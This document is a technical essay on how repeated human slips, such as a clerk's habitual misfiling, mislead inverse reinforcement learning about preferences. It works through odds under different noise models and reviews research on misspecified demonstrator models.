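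Suppose the clerk finds the Credit Notes folder by looking for the one that starts with "Credit". That works for years, until the firm adds a folder called Credit Checks and her description fits both. Her slips should begin when the new folder appears, and they should land in Credit Checks far more often than in Payroll. She can make these slips without any practice at using Credit Checks, and her preferences haven't changed.

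Nearness also matters, but it is harder to interpret. One of Norman's informants was about to pour tea into an opened can of tomatoes just to the left of the teacup, and another poured orange juice into a cup next to the intended glass. But the toilet and the laundry basket were in different rooms, so similar objects can attract an action without being close together. In an alphabetical list of folders, Credit Checks and Credit Notes are adjacent because their names are similar. If the clerk clicks Credit Checks instead of Credit Notes, she may have made a description error or just clicked a line too high. If she sorts the list by date and the two folders move apart, errors of aim should land on the new neighbours, while description errors should still land on Credit Checks.

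Designers try to prevent description errors by making objects differ in more than one way. *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (Holleis, 2009) gives the example of a car, where the openings for oil, water and brake fluid differ in size, position, colour and the way they open. With these differences, even a vague description of the right opening usually rules out the others.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence on modes, because it consists mainly of collected incidents and doesn't show how much the error rate rises with similarity. Norman also concedes that his theory doesn't explain why a speaker who said "You need a pencil to turn that slot" replaced "coin" with "pencil" in particular. The theory narrows down the possible substitutions, but a learner would need data to predict which ones a person will make and how often.

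### Telling the errors apart

When a clerk puts a credit note in the wrong folder, the choice of folder helps identify the error. After a capture error, the note will usually be in Invoices, where she files most documents. A description error will put it in a folder that resembles Credit Notes in name or appearance, even if she rarely uses that folder. Habit is an unlikely explanation for the lid on the coffee cup or the shirt in the toilet, because no one has a well-practised habit of doing either. The camera slip is less clear, because pressing the shutter button is the most common thing people do with a camera.

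After a mode error, the wrong folder may have nothing in common with the right one. Suppose the clerk can sort her folders by name or by date, and Credit Notes is third when they are sorted by name. If she forgets that they are now sorted by date, she may click on the third line, which is now Payroll, and file the credit note there. A learner with access to both orders could predict the wrong folder exactly, though the error looks random to anyone who hasn't compared them.

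Each kind of error should also respond to a different change. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises Norman's 1983 recommendations: better feedback to reduce mode errors, a better arrangement of the system to reduce description errors, and command sequences that don't overlap to reduce capture errors. If the firm renames Credit Checks and the slips stop, they were probably description errors. The test isn't perfect, because one change can reduce several kinds of slip. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2007), for example, recommend better feedback against both mode errors and capture errors.

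A lasting false belief can lead to the same clicks as a mode error. A clerk who was never told where credit notes go will make them whether or not she is busy, until someone corrects her. In a mode error, the false belief is temporary. A clerk who forgets how the list is sorted knows that it has two orders and could tell which is in use by looking. Her errors should therefore cluster after interruptions and mode changes, and become rarer when the display makes the mode obvious.

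Some errors combine a lasting false belief with a temporary one. A pilot who was never taught that the autopilot can change modes by itself has a lasting false belief about how it works, which will make him temporarily wrong about the current mode each time the autopilot changes it. Better training would help him more than a brighter display.

Similar names also don't establish that an error was a description error. The University of Alberta's *Human Error*, a set of lecture slides, describes the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali in Colombia. The crew meant to select a waypoint called Rozo and entered "R", but the waypoint chosen was Romeo. The slides present this as a mistake, although the similar names suggest a description error. If the crew believed that "R" stood for Rozo, they did what they intended, but their knowledge was wrong. If they knew the right code but acted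 on too loose a description of it, they entered the same letter through a slip.

### One action with several causes

Someone once bellowed "Come in" into a ringing telephone, and Norman classed this, with some doubt, as a mode error. Holleis and Georgia Tech have since classed it as an associative slip, but the categories Norman considered remain plausible. It could be a mode error because "Come in" would have been right for a knock at the door, a description error because a ring and a knock both fit the description "someone wants my attention", or a capture error because people in offices say it often.

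Other slips in Norman's collection are similarly hard to classify. A man who had been dictating into a hand-held microphone for an hour left the room to ask a question, then came back and picked up the telephone handset to continue. Norman calls this a mode error too, but it could also be a description error, because a handset and a microphone are similar objects that people hold and talk into. He lists turning the starter key when the engine is already running as a repeated step but notes that it could be a mode error, which is how Sellen and colleagues classify it.

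Some software errors are equally ambiguous. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes someone who edits a document for an hour, clicks to close it, and clicks Yes without thinking when a box asks whether to close without saving. It classes this as a capture slip because people routinely click Yes in such boxes. But Yes would have been right if the box had asked whether to save, so the click also fits the definition of a mode error.

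The choice between these categories makes little difference when inferring what the person wants. Under any of them, the man with the handset wanted to dictate and the user with the document wanted to keep an hour's work. The category matters more for predicting the next slip. If habit caused the user to lose the document, the risk should grow with how many boxes she has recently clicked Yes in. If she misjudged which question she was answering, the risk should depend more on how clearly the two boxes differ. Both causes may contribute to the same click, in which case a learner that must assign each slip to one category will get some of these predictions wrong.

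## How a repeated slip becomes evidence of a preference

If the clerk puts one credit note in Invoices and the next fifty in Credit Notes, a learner that allows for random noise will correctly treat the first as an error. Noise models handle isolated slips well, but they go wrong when the same slip keeps recurring.

Steinhardt and Evans set out this worry in a February 2017 blog post, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*. A misspecified model is one whose assumptions rule out the process that produced the data. In one of their examples, a person takes a drug that most people know doesn't work. She may believe that it works (a mistake), have picked up the wrong pill (a slip), or want its side effects (a choice). In another example, a person keeps forgetting her passwords, and an algorithm that infers goals from her key presses might conclude that she means to keep resetting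 them.

The worry slightly predates the post. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argued that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. He wrote that if a machine is to do better than the people it learns from, the model of their errors is "the main affair". In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman warned that a learner may wrongly infer that a person doesn't want an option when a bias repeatedly stops her from choosing it.

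### The argument step by step

Applied to slips, the argument runs as follows.

1. Slips recur in the same context and in the same direction.
2. Both standard noise models treat each departure from the best action as independent of the others, given the state.
3. Both models make any particular wrong action improbable unless the person values its result.
4. So each repetition of a slip multiplies the odds in favour of a reward function under which the slip was the right action.

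People repeat slips. Hardwick's participants kept pressing the old keys when they had little time, and a clerk who forgets which folder she opened last can misfile twenty documents in a row. Even if slips are rare in unhurried work, they can mislead a learner, because it learns where credit notes go mainly from credit notes, and the clerk may handle only three in a morning. If all three arrive during a long run of invoices and she misfiles them, her two hundred correct invoices don't show where the credit notes should have gone.

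When the clerk notices a misfiled note and moves it to the right folder, the recorded move counts as evidence for Credit Notes and roughly cancels the slip, but the slips she doesn't notice remain uncancelled.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir introduced an early and influential method that explicitly assumes a demonstrator's policy doesn't change with time or with anything she did or saw earlier. This lets them treat her actions as independent and multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the whole recording. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, derive the same independence for the Boltzmann-rational model and object that real people tend to do the same thing each time they are in the same situation.

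Their example is a person who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the learner's reward function is fixed so that she only wants a short walk, it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. If the learner is still inferring what she wants, it can explain the pattern only by adjusting the reward function, so it will infer that she likes something about the longer route.

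Including the last forty documents the clerk handled in the state might make her actions close to independent, because the state would then contain the history that makes her slips cluster. But neither noise model would explain why the errors go to Invoices in particular. The reward function could also depend on that history, which creates another problem.

Epsilon-noise gives every wrong folder the same small probability, so any particular wrong action is always improbable under it. A learner that assumes this kind of noise can't correct for systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows that people underestimate how long their work will take can see that she wanted to finish earlier. A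 learner that assumes only noise can't tell whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

The Boltzmann-rational model does allow an error to be common if the person values the wrong option almost as much as the right one. A learner might therefore conclude that the clerk slightly prefers Credit Notes but hardly minds which folder she uses. That conclusion about what she values would still be false. Indifference also can't explain why she chooses Invoices over and over, because someone who truly didn't mind would choose each of five folders a fifth of the time.

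### Three credit notes in the wrong folder

Suppose the clerk has five folders and the recording contains three credit notes, all filed under Invoices. The learner compares the true reward function, under which credit notes belong in Credit Notes, with a false one, under which they belong in Invoices. Before seeing the recording, it assigns the true one a probability of about 95%, making it 20 times as likely as the false one.

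With epsilon-noise and ε = 0.05, a clerk who wants a note in Invoices puts it there with probability 0.95. A clerk who wants it in Credit Notes puts it in Invoices with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Each slip therefore favours the false reward function by 0.95/0.0125 = 76 to 1. Because the model treats the slips as independent, three of them favour it by 76³, or about 439,000 to 1. Prior odds of 20 to 1 against the false reward function reduce this only to about 22,000 to 1.

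Under a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 3 and a value gap of 1 between the right folder and the others, each slip favours the false reward function by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1. Three slips favour it by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1.

Now suppose the learner knows that, in the middle of a run of invoices, the clerk puts a credit note in Invoices 40% of the time even though she wants it in Credit Notes. A clerk who wanted it in Invoices would still put it there 95% of the time. Each slip then favors the conclusion that she wants credit notes in Invoices by only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4 to 1.

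| What the learner assumes about errors | Odds from one slip for "wants Invoices" | Odds from three slips | Probability of "wants Credit Notes" after one slip | The same after three slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-noise, ε = 0.05 | 76 to 1 | about 439,000 to 1 | 21% | 0.005% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 3, gap of 1 | about 20 to 1 | about 8,100 to 1 | 50% | 0.25% |
| Slip rate of 0.4 towards Invoices in this context | about 2.4 to 1 | about 13 to 1 | 89% | 60% |

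The learner that allows for the slip also loses some confidence, as it should, because three slips in a row happen only 6.4% of the time at a slip rate of 0.4. Now suppose the clerk files a fourth credit note correctly, and the three remaining folders keep their error rate of 0.0125 each. A clerk who wants Credit Notes chooses it with probability 0.5625, and one who wants Invoices chooses it with probability 0.0125, so one correct filing favors Credit Notes by 45 to 1. This outweighs the three slips and raises the learner's confidence in the true reward function to about 98.5%. For a learner that assumes epsilon-noise, a correct filing cancels exactly one slip, so after the same four notes it is still more than 99% sure that she wants Invoices.

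A learner that allows for slips needs more evidence to recognize a real preference. If the firm did want these notes in Invoices, the learner with the 0.4 slip rate would need seven of them to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of that preference, while the epsilon-noise learner would need two.

A stronger prior would only delay the error. Four slips overturn prior odds of a million to one in favour of Credit Notes under epsilon-noise, and five do so under the Boltzmann-rational model, because the prior counts once while each slip multiplies the odds again. If the learner gave the false reward function zero prior probability, it could never find out that the firm had changed its filing rule.

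Another remedy is to let the learner estimate how noisy the person is. Steinhardt and Evans tried this in a simulation where Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. Their learner assumed that she acted optimally apart from Boltzmann-style noise, and it estimated both the strength of the noise and how much she valued finishing. A person who acts optimally would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, the learner gave a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate of how much she valued finishing returned to about where it had started. A learner that also allowed for a tendency to overweight the present never gave a high probability to her not caring. Procrastination isn't a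 slip, but like a slip it repeats in one direction, and estimating the noise removed the learner's false conclusion without showing whether Alice valued finishing.

The clerk's skill makes this remedy worse. If she files 99% of her invoices correctly and the learner estimates one ε for all her work, the estimate will settle near 0.01. Each misfiled credit note then counts as 396-to-1 evidence that she prefers to file them that way, and three together count as about 62 million to 1.

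A learner could instead estimate the noise separately for credit notes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar for robots, keeping the Boltzmann-rational model but giving each feature of a task its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature. This would help with a clerk who was careless about credit notes in general, but it wouldn't explain why this clerk makes the same error each time. Even if she chose folders for credit notes at random, three in a row would land in Invoices only once in 125 times, whereas a clerk who wanted them there would put all three there almost every time.

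Some methods avoid noise models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires someone to set a bound on how far a demonstrator may fall short of the best behaviour, and keeps every reward function consistent with that bound. If the bound is loose enough to cover the clerk's slips, her true reward function stays in the set, along with others she doesn't have, but if it is too strict, the learner discards the true one. This method doesn't treat a repeated slip as proof of a preference, but someone has to know in advance how much her slips worsen her performance.

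### When correct filings outnumber slips

All three notes in the example went to the wrong folder. Suppose instead that the clerk misfiles three of ten credit notes. Under epsilon-noise with ε = 0.05, if k notes go to Invoices and m go to Credit Notes, the evidence favours Invoices by 76^(k − m) to 1. With k = 3 and m = 7, it favours Credit Notes by 76⁴, or about 33 million to 1. The learner therefore infers her preference correctly, even though its account of her errors is wrong.

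Repeated slips reverse the inferred preference only if they outnumber the correct actions in the data the learner uses to judge the case. They don't have to be a majority. If she files 35% of credit notes correctly, puts 40% in Invoices and scatters the rest, the learner still infers that she prefers Invoices.

The same condition determines whether more data helps. Suppose her slips are independent and all go to Invoices. At a slip rate of 30%, slips will outnumber correct filings in about 22% of samples of three notes, but in only about 2% of samples of 25. At a slip rate of 60%, the figures are 65% and 85%. A longer recording therefore makes the learner less likely to be misled by early slips if the slip rate is below one half, but more likely to be wrong, and more confident in the wrong conclusion, if the rate is above one half.

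This condition explains why noise models often work, since in most tasks people do the right thing most of the time. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally. He doubts that it will be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

A learner that expects slips to go mostly in one direction doesn't have to infer a preference for the most frequent choice. With a slip rate of 0.4 towards Invoices, and the error rates used above for the other folders, the learner would favour Credit Notes until slips outnumbered correct filings by more than four to one. Evans and colleagues give a similar example with temptation in place of slips. A simulated agent goes out to eat three times, choosing a donut store twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that allowed only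 for noise inferred that the agent preferred donuts. A second learner, which also allowed for agents that give in to nearby temptations or plan around them, put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%. On the trip to the café, the agent had taken a longer route that avoided passing a donut store, which it would have had little reason to do if it liked donuts best.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café. That is too close to an even split to show that the learner was right, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits either.

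### Shrunken preferences

A learner can infer the right direction of a preference and still underestimate its strength. The Boltzmann-rational learner in the table assumed a value gap of 1. If it estimates the gap instead, it chooses the value that reproduces the clerk's frequencies. When she files seven notes correctly for every three she puts in Invoices, the formula gives β × gap = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That is less than a fifth of the value it would give if she cared just as much but slipped only 1% of the time, which is ln 99, or about 4.6.

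This would do little harm if every preference shrank by the same factor. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out that a learner that assumes the wrong overall noise level recovers the same reward function multiplied by a constant. An agent that always takes the highest-value action will act the same under either reward function. But slips shrink some preferences more than others. If the clerk misfiles 30% of credit notes and 1% of contracts, the learner will conclude that she cares about contracts more than five times as much.

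Unequal shrinking matters when the agent has to trade one thing off against another. With β = 3, the learner still infers that she prefers the right folder, but it estimates that folder's value at about 0.28, when it would have estimated 1.53 at a 1% slip rate. Suppose it has correctly learned from the rest of her work that avoiding an extra login is worth 0.5 to her, and the firm then requires an extra login to open the Credit Notes folder. The agent will misfile the note in Invoices, whereas with an estimate of 1.53 it would have logged in.

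The same thing can happen when a person never notices an option. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a short-sighted walker that could see only the nearby reward, so it went there and missed a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, its path made sense only if the two rewards were nearly equal.

### A preference that exists only after a run of invoices

Even with an overall slip rate of 30%, the clerk can slip more often than not in some contexts, and a random-noise model could infer a reversed preference from those. Suppose she files 100 credit notes, 40 of them after long runs of invoices. She misfiles 26 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60, all under Invoices.

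| Credit notes | Filed correctly | Filed under Invoices | Fitted β × gap in favour of Credit Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| The 40 after a long run of invoices | 14 | 26 | −0.62 |
| The other 60 | 56 | 4 | 2.64 |

A learner that pools the notes infers that they all belong in Credit Notes, and an agent that acts on this will file all 100 correctly. A learner that takes into account what came before each note will infer that a credit note belongs in Invoices if it follows a long run of invoices, and in Credit Notes otherwise. The clerk has no such preference, and probably nobody would. An agent that acts on this inference will misfile all 40 notes that follow a long run, more than the clerk misfiled.

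This can happen even if nobody splits the data on purpose, because a flexible reward function, such as a neural network that takes recent documents and the time of day as inputs, will pick up any regularity that improves its fit. Forbidding conditional preferences would be a poor solution because some are real. For example, before an audit, the clerk may want credit notes next to their invoices.

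Ordinary overfitting can produce a similar false preference. If a learner divides the notes into many groups of three, slips will outnumber correct filings in some groups by chance, even if her slip rate is the same everywhere. More data corrects this, because a chance cluster doesn't recur in the next month's recording. But when a cluster has a cause, it recurs, and more data makes the false preference look better established. Villin and colleagues find a related effect in a much milder case, where the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one. Even then, they write, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

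Testing the learner on new recordings won't reveal the error either. Suppose the clerk also files 4,000 invoices, all correctly. A learner that has inferred her true preference and predicts that she will act on it gets 4,070 of her 4,100 filings right. The learner with the invented exception gets 4,082 right, because it also predicts most of her slips. It should also do better on next month's documents, since she will keep slipping in the same circumstances. Even a learner that infers that every credit note belongs in Invoices would get 4,030 right, or over 98%.

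Steinhardt and Evans anticipated this problem with the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly on 99% of the days. They warn that under even slight misspecification, the correct model may predict worse than a wrong one.

A long run of invoices before a note changes how likely the clerk is to slip, so the demonstrator model should account for what came before the note. Neither standard noise model can represent this effect, so the learner instead infers that what she wants depends on what came before.

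### What a copying agent does with the same slips

An agent that only copies the clerk can make the same errors. If it takes her most frequent action and has access to the preceding documents, it too will misfile all 40 credit notes that follow a long run of invoices. If it reproduces her frequencies, it will misfile about 26 of them. It makes these errors because it copies hers, even though it has no habit that a run of invoices could strengthen.

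While the work stays the same, an observer might not be able to tell the copying agent from the one that inferred a reward. The two behave differently when the firm moves to new software, because only the inferred reward carries over, whether or not it is correct. The agent that inferred it will look for the new Invoices folder and put the same credit notes there, even if the new screens would have prevented the clerk's slip.

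The difference is greater if the firm lets the agent tidy old files. The clerk never did this in the recording, so the copying agent has nothing to imitate. The agent with the inferred reward function will find 14 credit notes that the clerk filed correctly even though they arrived after long runs of invoices, and it will move them to Invoices.

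## How much harm a wrong demonstrator model does

An agent that moves 14 correctly filed credit notes does obvious damage, but an example with an invented clerk can't show how serious the problem is in general. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers studied that question with simulations, proofs and a few human volunteers. Most of their simulated people planned badly, for example by looking only a few steps ahead or misjudging the odds, and hardly any made slips. Applying the results to capture errors and mode errors therefore requires some care.

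### Worse than ignoring the person

Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation, the standard formula that defines the value of a situation as the reward available now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Discounting the future more heavily produces a short-sighted person, and inflating the chance of good outcomes produces an optimist. They put these simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and had a learner infer which of 64 reward functions each person had.

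A learner that knew the person's bias did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10. The second learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. If all 64 reward functions were equally likely beforehand, a learner that ignored the behaviour would give the true one a probability of about 1.6%. A learner with the wrong model could give it less, because it became confident in a false reward function that fitted the behaviour better under its model. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality also did great harm in a driving simulation.

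None of these biases is a slip. Each simulated person's next action depends only on her reward function and current state, so her earlier actions can't draw her into a routine. The closest match to a mode error is a false belief about what an action will do, but the simulated people hold theirs all the time, while a clerk who forgets the mode is wrong only for a while. Still, both these biases and the misfiled credit notes mislead a learner because its model assigns too low a probability to the true explanation.

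Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. It did better even when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steady discounting for a person who looked a fixed number of steps ahead.

They didn't test this with slips, but the filing example suggests it holds for slips too. Suppose the clerk's slip rate after a run of invoices is 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.2. Starting from odds of 20 to 1 in favour of Credit Notes, three slips in a row cut the learner's confidence in her true preference to about 16%. One correct filing then raises it back to about 92%. The learner that assumed epsilon-noise remained confident in the wrong preference after the same four notes.

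Surprisingly, a bias can make a person easier to learn from. In the driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four possible reward functions, so her driving gave the learner almost no information about which one was hers. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. After observing her, a learner that accounted for her short planning horizon typically raised the probability of the true reward function from 25% to about 50%.

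Mode errors, such as typing the word "edit" in command mode, could be informative in a similar way. A capture error reveals less, because the clerk goes to Invoices out of habit whether or not she wants the note there.

### When the right action is still the most common

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from a learner's demonstrator model the learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. One of their theorems applies to slips because it doesn't depend on why the person departs from the model. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the correct optimal actions if and only if the actions the person takes most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

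For the clerk, this condition means that correct filings must outnumber slips. The theorem extends it to any task with a finite number of states and actions. The condition must hold in every state. If the learner's description of the state includes the preceding documents, the clerk's record fails the condition after long runs of invoices.

The word "exactly" also matters when two actions are equally good. Suppose the clerk can save a document from a toolbar or a menu with the same result, and out of habit she uses the toolbar 95% of the time. The learner will infer that she prefers the toolbar. An agent that acts on this inference does no harm at first, but if the firm later makes the toolbar slower, the agent may keep using it because the learner mistook her habit for a preference.

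An agent that has to make trade-offs needs to rank all the possible ways of behaving, including the mediocre ones, not just find the best action. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann-rational model guarantees the right ranking only if its sole error is in β and the person's actual β is the same in every state. Slips that affect credit notes more than contracts break this condition, which is why the learner in the filing example underestimated how much the clerk cared about credit notes.

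The same article gives a reason to keep some noise in the model. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the demonstrator departs from that assumption in any way, while one that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still has a guarantee under many departures, provided all that matters is which actions are best.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) reported a similar division for people who are still learning a task. If a person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, an observer can infer her preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more about her preferences. To bound the error in the whole reward function, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann-rationality. The result would cover slips that disappear with practice, but not capture errors that persist, because those keep the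 average shortfall from shrinking to zero.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

The 2023 theorems treat two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so they can't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, added a distance d between reward functions, which is 0 when the two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

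Let f be the learner's demonstrator model, which turns each reward function into the behaviour the learner expects, and let g be the process by which the person really behaves. The main condition for f to be "ε-robust" to g is:

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the reward and is unrelated to epsilon-noise. Suppose the clerk's true reward function is R₂, so her behaviour is g(R₂). The learner finds a reward function R₁ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model. The model is robust if R₁ is always within ε of R₂, whatever R₂ is. The full definition also requires that the learner's error stay within ε when its model is correct, that the person never behave in a way the model rules out, and that f and g differ.

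Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann-rational model fails this test for every ε below 1, even if g may differ from f only by a tiny amount. Suppose a clerk chooses between two folders, with β = 3. If she values the first folder 0.001 more than the second, she picks it 50.075% of the time. If she values it 0.001 less, she picks it 49.925% of the time. A change of 0.15 percentage points in her behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference. The distance between the two reward functions is 1, because d does not depend on how small the values are.

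The guarantee has to hold for every reward function, including those of people with weak preferences. A change of 0.15 points wouldn't endanger inferences about a clerk who picks the right folder 99% of the time. The theorem covers all departures from the model, including slips, but it doesn't show that rare slips ruin inferences about strong preferences. The 2023 condition is more useful in the clerk's case, because her slips after long runs of invoices are far from tiny.

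Skalse and Abate found the same fragility when the learner is slightly wrong about the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth when it comes one step later, or about what the person expects her actions to do. In both cases, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can exceed 0.5, which they describe as very large. Slips don't change how a person discounts the future, so the first result doesn't apply to them. The second error resembles a mode error, but in the theorem the person plans with the same false expectations throughout, so the result applies to a passing confusion only by analogy.

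These proofs also rely on the learner being free to choose among a vast range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of the problems may disappear if the learner considers fewer. A learner that only has to decide which folder each kind of document belongs in may be much safer, as long as the true answer is among its candidates.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already found a different worst case, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person's reward favours one end of the range. She prefers low numbers, but a strong quirk draws her to a tiny interval very close to 1. The learner sees a single action from that interval and infers that she prefers high numbers. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from what the learner's model of her predicts,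 yet the inferred reward is about as wrong as it could be.

Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the recording. A capture error also pulls the demonstrator towards one wrong action. But the construction relies on infinitely narrow intervals, which a list of five folders doesn't have, and a slip common enough to dominate the credit notes in a recording makes the noise model badly wrong about credit notes. The construction therefore doesn't describe well how slips do harm.

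### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues put more weight on a positive result. Under one condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error measures how far the learner's predicted probabilities are from the real ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the numbers that define the reward function, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the value of correct filing has made a wrong click less likely, raising it further must never make that click more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but they argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

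They tested the prediction in three small grid worlds, with people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this program's play, the learner estimated the landing pad's location more accurately, and they saw no sign that a small model error caused a terrible result.

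The players may have made slips, but the experiment didn't isolate them. The players' main error was failing to allow for gravity and crashing before moving far enough sideways. This looks more like false expectations or lack of skill than slips. The program also learned from all ten players together, which would tend to blur any one player's habits.

The clerk's capture errors violate the condition for the bound. Suppose that after a long run of invoices she slips at least 40% of the time, however much she cares about correct filing. As the value of correct filing rises, the probability that she clicks Invoices falls towards 40% and levels off, but the condition requires the logarithm of this probability to fall more and more steeply.

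Averaging the model error creates another difficulty. Suppose a learner assumes epsilon-noise with ε = 0.05, and one document in a hundred is a credit note that the clerk misfiles 40% of the time. The model error is about 1.1 for those notes but only about 0.01 on average, if the model is right about everything else. The other 99 documents carry no information about where credit notes belong, because the probabilities the model assigns to their filings don't change with the value of filing a credit note correctly. They therefore break the condition too. Averaging the curvature over all the documents could relax the condition, but c would then shrink along with the model error, and the bound would offer no extra protection.

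Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure reward error. By that measure, doubling every value in a reward function counts as a large change even though it alters no decision, and two opposite preferences count as close if both are weak. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether the curvature condition usually holds. The two results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues address average error under a special condition, while Skalse and Abate address the worst case over all reward functions.

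*Supervised Reward Inference* (February 2025) cited both groups' results as reasons to learn the demonstrator model from data. It summarised the earlier theorems as showing that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. That summary is fair if "incorrect" includes errors in the strength of preferences, but many wrong models can still produce a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions.

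### The case for fitting β

A learner might do well enough with a noise model if it measures how noisy the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) make the best case for this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They had people demonstrate tasks whose reward functions the learner already knew, and chose the β that best matched their demonstrations. The learner then used this β to infer reward functions it didn't know.

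One study compared a fitted β with a default of 1 in simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. The learner saw five demonstrations for each of four known reward functions, then five for an unknown one. When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true β.

Fitting β also helped agents perform better under some systematic biases, such as when the demonstrator was short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it didn't help when the demonstrator was optimistic. Even where fitting helped, a learner that knew the actual bias often did much better. For very short-sighted demonstrators, the Boltzmann-rational model could match the behaviour almost perfectly and still fail to identify the reward, because many reward functions fitted equally well.

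Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using controls the researchers had made slippery. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the person's demonstrations for the other four. The fitted β again did better than the default β. For comparisons, where people only had to choose the better of two routes, the fitted and default β did about equally well because people made few errors.

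The researchers present these gains in graphs, and seven people are too few to settle much. The study also provides little evidence about slips. The participants had no practised routine to fall into, and when slippery controls make a move go wrong, the person still intended the action.

Ghosal and colleagues also explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes no errors, her true reward function explains her behaviour as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If she makes an error, the probability of that error under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the filing example, one misfiled note favours the false preference by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 148 to 1 at β = 5.

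*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) found the same asymmetry with a newer algorithm. When the algorithm had little data, it did best if it assumed a lower β than the true one. The test used simulated experts with different amounts of random noise, so it confirms the earlier result but doesn't extend it to slips.

This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorems imply that any error in β is harmless. The results differ because of the amount of data and the reward functions the learner may choose. With unlimited data, a learner that overestimates β can compensate by scaling down the reward function. Villin and colleagues (2026) note that this works only if the rescaled function is within the range the learner allows. A learner with five demonstrations and a fixed list of candidates may not have a suitably scaled-down version of the true reward function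 on its list, so it picks a different one.

A low β protects against a few early slips. If a learner starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of Credit Notes and assumes β = 0.5, it still assigns about 82% probability to the clerk's true preference after three slips in a row. But it also learns slowly from her correct actions, and needs six correct filings to learn as much as it would from one at β = 3. If slips outnumber correct filings, it still eventually reaches the wrong conclusion.

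### One β for every action

Fitting a single β assumes that all the clerk's actions are equally trustworthy. Suppose half the documents in her calibration task are contracts and half are credit notes that follow long runs of invoices. She misfiles one contract in a thousand and 40% of the credit notes, so her overall error rate is about 20%. With five folders and a value gap of 1, the best-fitting β is about 2.8.

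At that β, each filing counts as evidence of about 16 to 1 for the folder she chose over any other. A correctly filed contract should count as about 4,000 to 1, because she almost never gets contracts wrong. The learner therefore needs three contracts to learn what it should have learned from one. A misfiled credit note also counts as 16 to 1 in favour of the wrong folder, when it should count as only about 2.4 to 1. The fitted β is too low for contracts and too high for credit notes because it reflects her average accuracy across both.

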